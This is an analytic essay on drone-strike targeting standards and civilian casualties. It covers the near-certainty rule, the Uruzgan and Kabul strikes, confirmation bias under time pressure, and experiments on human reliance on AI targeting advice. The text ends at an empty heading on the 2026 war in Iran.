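Whether a stricter rule is worth the strikes it blocks depends largely on how often the chance to strike returns. Suppose a force has 40 possible strikes in which it is 91% sure of the target, and a new rule requires 95%. The rule blocks all 40, which would have killed about 36 lawful targets and four other people. If a wrongful death is nine times as bad as a correct strike is good, as in the earlier example, the blocked strikes would have done slightly more good than harm (36.4 − 3.6 × 9 = 4). But if further watching lets the force confirm and kill five of the 36 later, the stricter rule does better. That seems likely for a man who sleeps in the same village every night, but not for a courier passing through once.

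The argument about delay is a strong reason not to send every decision to the White House, but it does not count against requiring near certainty. The 2017 rules show that a government can delegate approval and keep the same standard for bystanders, so a colonel who can decide in five minutes may still have to hold fire if there is a child in the courtyard.

The Pakistan study offers critics some reassurance, since it found no sudden drop in strikes or combatant deaths when the standard changed. But its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real drop in either. Any doubts about the study's finding on civilians should apply equally to this one.

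Another objection is that restraint puts soldiers at risk. In Afghanistan, General McChrystal introduced an award for "courageous restraint". Raman and colleagues report that the initiative soon failed because it saved civilians but increased American casualties. They still want the near-certainty standard to apply in declared war zones, and cite philosophers who hold that soldiers should accept some extra risk to spare civilians.

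That proposal goes too far for troops under fire, who may die while a drone crew works towards near certainty. But this danger is a weak objection to the actual presidential rules, because the 2017 and 2022 versions both exempt self-defence, and most of the strikes they cover are against people who are not shooting at anyone at the time. Just Security argues that in such cases the law itself may require something close to near certainty, so relaxing the policy would not necessarily make a less certain strike lawful.

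### Civilian deaths and civilian protection since 2025

The looser rules came with a much wider use of force. In 2025 the United States attacked targets in Iran, Iraq, Nigeria, Somalia, Syria and Yemen, as well as boats at sea. It carried out 126 operations in Somalia, according to New America's *A Guide to Trump’s Second-Term Military Strikes and Actions* (2026).

In August 2026 the Pentagon sent Congress the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. All the civilian deaths it acknowledges for 2025 come from three air strikes in Yemen:

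| Date | Place | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2025 | Sanaa | 5 | 25 |
| 17 April 2025 | Ras Isa port | 80 | 171 |
| 28 April 2025 | Near Saada | 68 | 47 |
| Total | | 153 | 243 |

The Pentagon had acknowledged two civilians killed and two injured for 2024, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The new total is uncertain because the Pentagon's description of the Saada strike gives 47 killed and 68 injured, the reverse of the figures in its table. If the description is right, the total is 132 killed and 264 injured. The Pentagon does not state whether drones or piloted aircraft carried out these strikes.

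It is also unclear whether the near-certainty rule applied to these strikes. The White House justified the Yemen campaign as self-defence, which the 2017 rules partly exempt. The Associated Press (2026) describes tanker trucks burning at the port of Ras Isa and reports that U.S. Central Command said at the time that it had hit the port to cut off the Houthis' fuel and revenue. It is very hard to see how anyone could have been nearly certain that such an attack would hurt no civilians. Either the rule did not apply, somebody approved an exception, or the forecast was badly wrong.

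Human Rights Watch wants the attacks on Ras Isa and on a migrant detention centre in Saada investigated as possible war crimes. The Pentagon decided that payments to the victims' families were not appropriate for any of the three strikes. Its investigators did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, because the areas were contested, and relied instead on intelligence, imagery and public reports.

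The Pentagon counts civilian casualties only if it finds it "more likely than not" that a strike caused them. This is a reasonable test for a single incident, but it can make a total too low. If ten strikes each had a 40% chance of having killed one civilian, the expected number of deaths would be four, but the official count would be zero. In February 2026 the military was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen. Zahn (2026) argues in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the military has yet to account for dozens of victims.

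Corrections can take years. U.S. Africa Command did not accept until 2025 that its April 2018 strike near El Burr, Somalia, had killed a teenage boy. It had already acknowledged that the strike killed a woman and a child, and it identified the boy as a third victim after outside groups sent new information and staff re-examined the video. The command has confirmed no civilian deaths from its 2025 operations, but three reports of harm remained open.

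Turse reports that government officials called the Pentagon's document "sickening" and a "joke", partly because it counts no civilians among those killed in the boat strikes. According to Airwars, Hegseth told Congress in May 2026 that there was "no country on planet Earth that takes more measures" to minimise civilian harm.

His department has cut many of the people who did that work. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon set up in 2023 to help forces avoid and learn from civilian deaths, went from 40 staff to nine during 2025. Before the cuts, it had trained 212 people from military commands and other agencies. It has since developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Wes Bryant, who led those assessments until the department pushed him out, told Turse that the centre now has almost no influence on operations.

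Defence officials also told Turse that the remaining staff are not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the missile strike on the school in Minab, which killed at least 175 people, according to the *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* from Senator Reed's office. The best-placed specialists therefore cannot find out whether such a disaster came from a weak rule or from a failure to follow a strict one.

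## Deciding under time pressure

A planned strike gives people time to look for a second source, have someone review the file, and wait. A short deadline removes these options, because an informant may need a day to visit a house, and a lawyer at another base needs at least enough time to read the file. With ten minutes left, a commander may have only the live video and whatever the crew already believes about it.

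Commanders sometimes have to decide quickly. If waiting will lead to deaths, waiting has negative value in the earlier formula, and a commander can reasonably fire on less evidence, but only if the deadline is real. In two of the best-known mistaken American strikes, at Uruzgan in 2010 and Kabul in 2021, people watched their targets for hours and still acted as if they were out of time.

Strikes can also go wrong when the emergency is real. In April 2011 a Predator killed two American servicemen by mistake while a platoon was under fire in Afghanistan's Helmand province. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, senior officers say drones have made it much easier to tell friend from foe, but video can also lead commanders to act "before they fully understand what they're seeing".

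### What changes when a strike is self-defence

American troops in Afghanistan could fire in self-defence at anyone who showed "hostile intent", meaning a threat of imminent force against them. Under a 2005 change to the rules, quoted in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021), forces at any level could judge whether a threat was imminent, and imminent did "not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". The traditional test is much narrower and requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". It comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces sank in 1837.

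The broader definition exists for a good reason, since troops who see fighters setting up a mortar should not have to wait for the first round. But it has no time limit, so a threat can count as "imminent" for hours while the supposed attackers drive away.

Calling a strike self-defence can also change who approves it. In Uruzgan, the decision to attack three vehicles could have fallen to any one of three people, depending on how officers described the target. This table draws on Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, part of an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory based on the US Army's investigation file.

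| Description of the target | Who had to approve |
|---|---|
| A senior Taliban commander on a target list | A higher headquarters |
| Fighters in a residential compound | The special forces headquarters at Kandahar |
| An imminent threat in open country | The captain on the ground |

The captain had suspected early on that a Taliban commander was in the convoy. His air controller told investigators that the captain still thought so when he ordered the attack, but the captain said he had discounted the idea. By treating the vehicles as an imminent threat, he could approve the strike himself, and nobody had to consult a lawyer first.

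Less than six months earlier, the German colonel who ordered the strike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz had also relied on self-defence. He declared "troops in contact", the emergency call for soldiers exchanging fire with the enemy, although his base was 10 km away and no other coalition troops were nearby. The American pilots wanted to scatter the crowd with a show of force, but he overruled them, as Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* recounts.

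### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, about a dozen American special forces soldiers and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. A few miles to the north, the crew of an American gunship spotted vehicles driving in the dark.

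The vehicles held more than 30 civilians, including shopkeepers, students, people with medical appointments and families with small children. Most were Hazaras, a minority whom the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. A Predator crew in Nevada took over the watch from the gunship, with help from video analysts in Florida. The crew radioed the air controller in Khod, who advised the captain, though neither man could see the convoy.

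| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 04:54 | The gunship reports the vehicles. The air controller calls them "bad" and says the team must work on getting enough evidence to attack. |
| About 05:10 | The Predator crew begins watching. |
| 05:36–05:38 | The analysts report one child, then two. The pilot tells the controller there are "two possible children". |
| 05:41 | The pilot reports the "potential use of human shields". The captain asks for helicopters. |
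| 06:17 | The travellers stop to pray, which the crew takes as a sign that they are Taliban. |
| 06:40 | The crew notes that the vehicles are now heading west instead of towards Khod. |
| Soon after 07:10 | An analyst writes that the vehicles are too far from the troops to be flanking them. The pilot does not pass this on. |
| 07:40 | The controller reports that the captain has established positive identification. |
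| After 08:20 | The headquarters at Kandahar decides to have the vehicles stopped and searched. The captain does not know. |
| 08:46 | Two helicopters attack on the captain's orders. |

The captain based his identification on weapons, the apparent age and sex of the passengers, and intercepted messages, according to *Anatomy of a tragic error*, The Week's condensed version of a Los Angeles Times investigation. All three kinds of evidence were weak. The crew and analysts thought they had seen three rifles, but the travellers had no weapons. The analysts had counted no women, although several were on board. Nothing in the messages linked them to these vehicles.

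Some doubts reached the captain in a weaker form. When the pilot mentioned two possible children at 07:38, the controller asked whether he meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed that they were about 12. The controller replied that a child of 12 or 13 with a weapon "is just as dangerous". No one had seen either child with a weapon. The convoy included boys aged three and four.

Staff at the Kandahar headquarters were watching the same video. A captain three weeks into the job ran the night shift and did not wake his senior officers. His replacement arrived at 07:35, saw that the vehicles were moving away from Khod, and fetched a military lawyer, Brad Cowan. Cowan asked how far away they were and was told 12.8 km. He advised that there were insufficient grounds for an air strike because he saw no sign of hostile intent. He also reasoned that anyone recognisable as a child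 in such a poor picture must be quite young.

Another unit offered helicopters to stop the vehicles so that troops could search them, and the headquarters accepted. But it had no quick way to tell the captain in Khod, whose satellite radio was probably off to save the battery. Staff would have had to send a text message to the drone crew in Nevada, which would have radioed the controller, who would have asked the captain to switch on a satellite phone. The captain said he had told Kandahar that he was about to attack. The officer on duty said that if such a message had arrived, "we would have stopped that". Investigators could not establish whether it had, because the message records they received ended at 06:50.

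More senior officers did not necessarily understand the situation better. A colonel at Bagram, the next headquarters up, pressed Kandahar for a strike because he mistakenly thought the convoy was approaching Khod. He had not looked at a map and had missed the symbol on the video that showed the vehicles' direction. The vehicles had started about 5.5 km from the troops and were about 15 km away when the helicopters attacked.

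The captain thought the vehicles could reach the troops in 15 to 20 minutes, an officer at Kandahar thought 35 to 45, and one of the helicopter pilots thought about three hours. The vehicles would have had to average 38 km/h in a straight line to cover 12.8 km in 20 minutes. For much of the morning they had rarely gone faster than 16 km/h, though they had since sped up. The captain had reasons to be afraid, although they did not show who was in the vehicles. Women and children were leaving nearby villages, which often happened before an attack, and he could hear fighting to the south.

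After the first missiles, the helicopter crews saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women were present, and stopped firing. American investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, while village elders counted 23. The US Army paid compensation for 23 deaths.

### What the Uruzgan investigators concluded

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army investigation, blamed several parties. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's summary, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), reported that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. The command posts had failed to analyse the situation properly, and the captain did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. Rear Admiral Gregory Smith, a military spokesman, said of the crew, "They did not report the ambiguity of what they were seeing", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's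 *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*.

The crew's commanding officer thought this was unfair. He told investigators that the air controller had been eager to strike before the Predator arrived, and that the crew's private remarks had not affected what the pilot said on the radio. The exchange at 04:54 shows he was right about the controller. His second claim is much harder to accept, because the pilot added "possible" when he reported the children and left out the analyst's warning about distance.

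General McChrystal reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones. McHale had no power to recommend discipline for the drone crew, who belonged to the Air Force, so he asked it to investigate them. Nobody faced a court-martial. According to Holder, McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, though the strike went against the intention of McChrystal's 2009 order to limit civilian casualties.

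### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, American forces were in the last days of their evacuation from Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bombing at an airport gate had killed 13 American troops and 169 Afghans. The Post Millennial reported that intelligence had warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, and that the military believed it had to hit the car before it got closer to the airport.

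A strike cell in Qatar responsible for disrupting such plots began following a white Corolla around the city. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. The Intercept (2021) reports that aircraft tracked him for eight hours. People expecting a bomb mistook his ordinary errands for preparations for an attack. The New York Times later reported that the suspicious containers he loaded into the car probably held water.

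Late that afternoon, Ahmadi drove into the courtyard of his family's home, and a drone fired a missile at the car. It killed him, two other men and seven children, the youngest aged two, according to CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in conflict. The video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, but those watching "100% did not pick up on the child", according to Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, quoted by CBS News.

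Said interviewed 29 people and attributed the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. Said did not publicly name the officer who approved the strike. Because the full report was classified, much less is known about who had doubts and what became of them than in the Uruzgan case.

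Said also stressed to reporters that he had weeks to study data the strike cell had to make sense of "in a matter of hours", according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. He called the strike unique and warned against drawing conclusions about other drone operations. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* rejects this, arguing that Said's own account raises questions about the drone programme's basic methods. That seems right, because eight hours is longer than many crews get and following a suspect by video is a standard method. The unusual part was the fear of another bombing, which made a harmless routine look threatening.

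Said left any discipline to commanders, and in December 2021 the Pentagon announced that nobody would be punished. By contrast, 16 service members, including a general, were punished after an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and killed 42 people, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Investigators in that case found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Discipline seems to depend more on whether someone broke a rule than on how many people died. This may be fair to individuals, but if nobody in Kabul broke a rule, the rules were not enough to protect Ahmadi's family.

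### How suspicion becomes certainty

Both investigations found that people had dismissed or missed evidence that did not fit their theory. The Uruzgan transcript has many examples of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to explain away the rest. When the drone crew saw no weapons, the pilot said that the men were hiding them under their clothes. When the vehicles turned away from Khod, the crew thought they might be circling round to attack. An investigator asked the air controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the strike. He answered, "travelled north", which would have meant turning round and going home.

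This bias can make a crew's judgement less accurate the longer it watches. Suppose a crew is 50% sure that a convoy is hostile. It then sees the people do ten things that fighters and civilians are equally likely to do, such as stopping to pray or changing direction. The crew should still be 50% sure. But if it treats each action as one and a half times as likely to come from fighters as from civilians, it will become 98% sure.

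Reports also became more alarming as people passed them on:

| What people first saw or requested | What it became |
|---|---|
| Two children | "Possible children", then adolescents, then potential fighters |
| Two SUVs and a pickup | "Technical trucks with heavy weapons" |
| Vehicles driving west, away from the troops | A possible "flanking" movement, then part of an encirclement |
| A precautionary request for aircraft | An emergency call from troops already in contact |

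The last of these changes was especially dangerous. Special forces used the term "AirTIC" when they wanted aircraft nearby in case of a fight. By the time the request reached the helicopter base, it had become a "TIC", or troops in contact. The helicopter crews took off believing that up to 50 Taliban were about to overrun a small American team they knew well. They could not see the Predator's video, so they had little reason to question what they had been told.

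Many people were also afraid of failing the troops on the ground. The Predator pilot told investigators that treating the convoy as a possible flanking force was "the most conservative call" because it kept American soldiers safe. This surprised one of the investigators, a former brigade commander, who thought a conservative call meant not firing. The pilot's reasoning makes sense for warning soldiers about a possible attack, which does little harm, but it is a bad reason to withhold evidence that there may be no attack, especially from the person deciding whether to kill.

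Holder argues instead that the crew and the air controller wanted to strike from the beginning and treated the rules as a list of things to find: weapons, adult men and a threatening movement. In this account, they never seriously asked whether the passengers might be civilians. Holder concedes that one case cannot show how common this is, but the explanation fits the crew's behaviour very well. It is less convincing as a criticism of legal rules in general, because Cowan applied the same rules at Kandahar and advised against the strike. But even Cowan told investigators that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times". The definition therefore excludes very little, since it covered an unarmed convoy that was driving away from the troops.

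### Experiments on decisions to shoot

Laboratory research suggests that people rely more on their expectations when they have less time. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), the psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues had students play a video game in which men appeared holding either a gun or a harmless object. Players pressed one button to shoot and another to hold fire. The first two studies each had about 40 players. When players had 850 milliseconds to respond, the target's race mainly affected their speed. When the researchers cut this to 630 milliseconds, race affected their mistakes, and players shot unarmed black men more often than unarmed white men.

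Keith Payne found a similar pattern in *Prejudice and Perception* (2001). People briefly saw a black or white face and then had to say whether an object was a gun or a tool. Without a deadline, they identified guns faster after seeing a black face. When they had only half a second to answer, they also mistook tools for guns more often after a black face.

Players in Correll's game gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one, but lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. A player who wanted the highest score should therefore have fired whenever the chance of a gun was above one in three. A drone crew that fears missing an attack on troops much more than making a mistaken strike may set itself a similarly low threshold without realising it.

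Danger has a similar effect on trained people. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (2012), Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues tested 36 police officers with and without the threat of being hit by return fire. Under threat, the officers shot more often at suspects who were surrendering.

These experiments involve split-second choices by people who can see the target directly. No public experiment seems to have given drone crews several hours of ambiguous video and a supposed deadline, so nobody knows how much time pressure raises their error rate.

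### When help comes too late

Crews have good reason to fear acting too late. On 8 September 2009, Taliban fighters ambushed Afghan forces and their American trainers in the village of Ganjgal, in eastern Afghanistan. The trainers called for artillery and helicopters, not drones. Staff at a nearby operations centre refused or delayed much of the artillery fire, partly because they were worried about civilians and unsure where friendly troops were. Helicopters arrived more than an hour after the fighting began. Three Marines, a Navy medic and at least eight Afghans died, and an American soldier died of his wounds the following month.

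William Swenson, an Army captain who fought at Ganjgal, complained to investigators that people in a distant office had second-guessed him. The investigators found that negligent leadership at the operations centre had contributed directly to the deaths in the battle. Senior officers had been absent, and the staff they left in charge did not understand how desperate the situation was. The Army reprimanded two officers.

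Ganjgal and Uruzgan differed in how immediate the threat was, as well as in how cautiously staff responded. On both occasions, inexperienced or poorly informed staff were running a command post without their senior officers. At Ganjgal they doubted soldiers who were already under fire, and at Uruzgan they failed to question a prediction that soldiers would soon be attacked. Under the sliding scale, commanders can justify acting on less evidence when troops are already under fire, but they should usually check a prediction of an attack.

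Rules written after a mistaken strike can make it more likely that a necessary strike is withheld, and vice versa. As commanders restricted air power in Afghanistan, some air controllers complained that the rules put protecting Afghan civilians ahead of defending American and allied troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The same magazine's *Holding Fire Over Afghanistan* describes an aircrew that held its fire because neither it nor the ground commander could establish who the people below were. Without knowing who they were, nobody can say whether that decision saved civilians or let fighters escape.

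### Making rushed decisions safer

The simplest remedy is to keep watching. At Kandahar, the officer responsible for air support suggested following the Uruzgan convoy to see where it went and whom it met. His commander worried that the vehicles might reach a compound, where a strike would be harder to justify. This is a real drawback of waiting if the passengers are fighters, but the ease of a strike in open country is not evidence that they are. Stopping and searching the vehicles would probably have shown whether they were, though it would have put soldiers at some risk.

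A drone's ability to keep watching does not guarantee fewer mistakes. Vavrichek (2014), in *The Future of Drone Strikes*, cites an analysis of strikes in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 that found drone strikes ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by piloted aircraft. Differences between their missions may explain part of the gap. Extra time helps only if people use it to test their theory about who they are watching. Before waiting, a crew should decide what it would expect to see if the people were civilians.

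Another remedy is to give someone the job of arguing against the strike. Said's review recommended doing more to prevent confirmation bias, and this is an obvious way to do it. But the Uruzgan crew already had a safety observer in Nevada, whose duties included checking that they had met the rules of engagement. He joined shortly before the attack, when everyone had already decided what they were seeing. A sceptic needs to follow the case from early on, with access to the analysts' original reports, and should not share responsibility for finding the target.

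The sceptic also needs some power. After the April 2018 strike near El Burr in Somalia, military documents published by The Intercept recommended telling analysts that "accuracy is more important than speed" and allowing anyone in the operations centre to speak up at any point. Both are worthwhile, but the analysts in Florida spoke up several times about Uruzgan, and the drone crew dismissed their concerns. A better rule would let the sceptic delay a strike for a few minutes unless troops were already under fire.

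Direct contact between analysts and the commander would have helped even more. The Florida analysts could text the drone crew and Kandahar, but they could not talk to the captain or his air controller, and they did not know what the pilot was telling either of them. One analyst complained that the crew's "desire to engage targets gets in the way". More voices on a busy radio channel could confuse a commander in a firefight, so analysts might speak to the commander directly only when they disagreed with the crew. At a minimum, the pilot should have to repeat the analysts' words exactly and say who disagreed.

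More careful language would also help. McHale wanted the military to stop using "military-age male" because it implied that all adult men were fighters, and McChrystal agreed. Later Army guidance warned that words such as "flanking" can suggest hostile intent without evidence. A crew can report that three vehicles are driving west at 16 km/h and leave the commander to consider why.

Perhaps the most useful remedy is to agree in advance on the conditions for calling off the attack. When the captain in Khod asked for helicopters, he could have told the crew that the case for self-defence would lapse if the vehicles passed the last road back to the village or if an analyst reported a child. Both conditions would have been met by about 07:10. The analyst who doubted the flanking theory had already noticed that the convoy had driven past every turning it could have used.

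Such conditions should send the decision back through the normal approval process, with a lawyer and someone who has not spent the night watching the screen. At Uruzgan, that would have given the decision to the headquarters at Kandahar, which wanted to stop and search the vehicles. The conditions should not make a target permanently immune, because fighters could exploit them by travelling with children.

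## When software recommends the target

In Uruzgan and Kabul, the people watching the video formed the mistaken theory themselves. Software can now suggest a target before anyone has looked at the evidence. Armed forces call this software a decision-support system because a person must still approve the attack, whereas an autonomous weapon can attack without further approval. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues that regulators have concentrated on autonomous weapons and overlooked the risks of software that only advises.

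The best-known risk is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a program's advice despite good reason to think it is better than one's own judgement.

### What the software hands over

The result on the screen can take several forms, and each leaves different questions for the person who approves the strike.

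| Output | Example | What the approver still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A box on the video labelled "rifle" | Whether the person holding it is a fighter |
| Confidence score | A 90% chance that a man belongs to an armed group | Whether the score is accurate, and where he is now |
| Ranked list | Possible targets in order of priority | Whether each one is lawful |
| Proposed strike | A target matched with a weapon | All of the above, and the harm to bystanders |

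People can easily mistake a high position on a target list for high certainty about the target's identity. Suppose a program multiplies each target's military value by the chance that the identification is right. A suspected commander with a value of 10 and a 50% chance of being the right man scores 5, while an ordinary fighter with a value of 1 and a 95% chance scores 0.95. The program ranks the commander first even though his identification is much less certain.

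### What the approver needs to know

An overall accuracy figure can hide poor performance in the conditions of a particular strike. If a detector is right 95% of the time in daylight and 70% at dusk, and 90% of the test video was shot in daylight and the rest at dusk, its overall accuracy is 92.5%. A commander deciding whether to fire at dusk needs to know the 70% figure.

A score of 90% is trustworthy only if about 90% of the people given it are fighters. To check this, somebody has to find out who those people were. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* that this is difficult when a military assumes that the people it killed were combatants unless someone proves otherwise.

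The approver also needs the date of the underlying evidence, since a recommendation produced this morning may depend on a photograph taken years ago.

The approver must know which sources the program has already used, to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Senior Israeli officers could not always check this because, according to the NZ Herald, the reports they received did not show how the intelligence was obtained. Two reports that seemed to support each other might therefore have come from the same program.

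### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Holbrook and colleagues had people play the role of someone deciding on drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each picture marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether the symbol had marked enemies or civilians. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but it actually agreed or disagreed with them at random.

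| | Students in a laboratory | American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision to kill or spare when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct answers after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among the students and 24 among the online group, who then did worse than chance. Across all rounds, accuracy fell about half as much, because people almost never changed their answers when the robot agreed.

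Holbrook and colleagues did not recruit either group for military experience, and they accept that the task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures". It tested participants' memory of a symbol, which they could not check once the symbol had disappeared, whereas a drone crew can usually look again.

Some of this may not have been overtrust. Participants never learned which answers were right, and their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55%. Someone that unsure would expect even a perfect robot to disagree nearly half the time, so following it may have seemed reasonable. But this makes the result more worrying for real strikes, because a commander who never learns whether earlier recommendations were correct is in much the same position.

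Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and changed their answers 23% of the time.

When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate at which people changed their answers was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a modest background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most prone to automation bias. However, they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the figures measure how much people relied on the advice, not whether they relied on it too much.

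### Experiments with military participants

In 2025, researchers gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the algorithm was wrong on the easier questions, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8% of cases and the public in 18%. (The study also gives figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which seem to be shares of all the easier trials with an algorithm's advice, right or wrong.)

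The cadets knew more about AI than the public and did better in practice, answering 77% of questions correctly against 52%. The 8% and 18% estimates allow for these differences, but the study cannot show that military training was the cause. The researchers also surveyed the public three years before the cadets, when AI tools were less familiar.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and call this algorithm aversion. The figure is probably misleading. It too appears to be a share of all the easier trials, but only about half of those had correct advice, so the rejection rate when the advice was correct would be roughly 90%. Many of these "rejections" presumably came from people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

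Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's output even when it is correct, can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

The largest military experiment found aversion to software recommendations rather than automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting program and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was largest when many civilians were at risk, and it disappeared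 when participants received more detailed information.

This is good evidence that military personnel do not automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's, but weaker evidence that they review either one well. Someone who approves human recommendations too readily could be slightly stricter with software and still miss most mistakes. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, explanations also made people evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. That is more useful than greater trust, because a wrong recommendation can come with a persuasive explanation.

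Australian researchers found that software labels made no measurable difference when trainee officers decided whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 trainees control of a remote gun and showed them video of someone approaching friendly troops. Some clips had labels like those an object-detection program would add, and some of the labels were wrong.

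The trainees needed help. In one set of clips, the published coefficients suggest that they made the right decision about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera. Yet the labels had no significant effect on the accuracy of their decisions, whether the labels were right or wrong. The researchers had warned that labels might be wrong, so the trainees may have ignored them altogether. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

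Experience does not always protect people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI program. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

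People seem to follow a machine most when the evidence is hard to read and they believe the machine is good at the task, which would explain why these results differ. The radiologists had just seen the machine get ten cases right, whereas the Australian trainees could see the person for themselves and had been told to expect errors. If this is right, automation bias could get worse as targeting software improves, because reviewers will see fewer mistakes and have less reason to look for them.

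Research on serving officers has mostly measured their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what affects their trust in AI for strategic decisions. A survey like this cannot show whether they would notice a wrong target. In *Robots in the moral loop*, nobody who received a robot's advice on a military dilemma reported following it blindly, but people may not realise how much advice has influenced them. The most useful experiment would give experienced targeting staff realistic files, some of them wrong, and count how many errors they caught, but no such experiment seems to be public.

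### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli program that gives Palestinians a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group, the NZ Herald reports. In a passage that a reader quoted in response to Schneier, *Black Box Warfare* summarises allegations that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war in Gaza and that many operators approved its suggestions "in as little as 20 seconds".

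The Israeli military rejected this account when it appeared in 2024, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Its procedures require a trained analyst to identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. The denial is hard to reconcile with the reported percentage score, unless the military means that it never identified someone as a militant from the score alone.

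Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute the results to the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept. Both explanations could be partly true. "As little as 20 seconds" describes the fastest reviews, not the average, and a procedure can require an analyst's approval without requiring a long review. If commanders had decided to accept weak evidence, longer reviews would not have helped much.

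Reviewers might have hurried because there were so many names. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours to review, which 20 analysts on 12-hour shifts could finish in a day. At ten minutes each, they would need nearly four weeks.

Lavender recommends people to target but not which weapon to use. Public accounts do not establish how many of the resulting strikes involved drones, so the case is mainly evidence about how approval works when software supplies the names.

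Even if every recommendation were lawful, such software could greatly increase the number of civilians killed. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year and a program that finds 50 a day. If each strike killed one civilian, attacking the analysts' targets would kill 100 civilians a year, and attacking the program's would kill more than 18,000. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and in the past armed forces often lacked the capacity to attack every lawful target.

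Shereshevsky suggests presuming that software-assisted strikes are illegal when civilian harm exceeds a fixed level, or allowing them only against high-value targets. These limits would address total harm, which checking each name cannot do. But Shereshevsky accepts that nobody knows whether forces without the software would have caused much less destruction.

### The 2026 war in Iran

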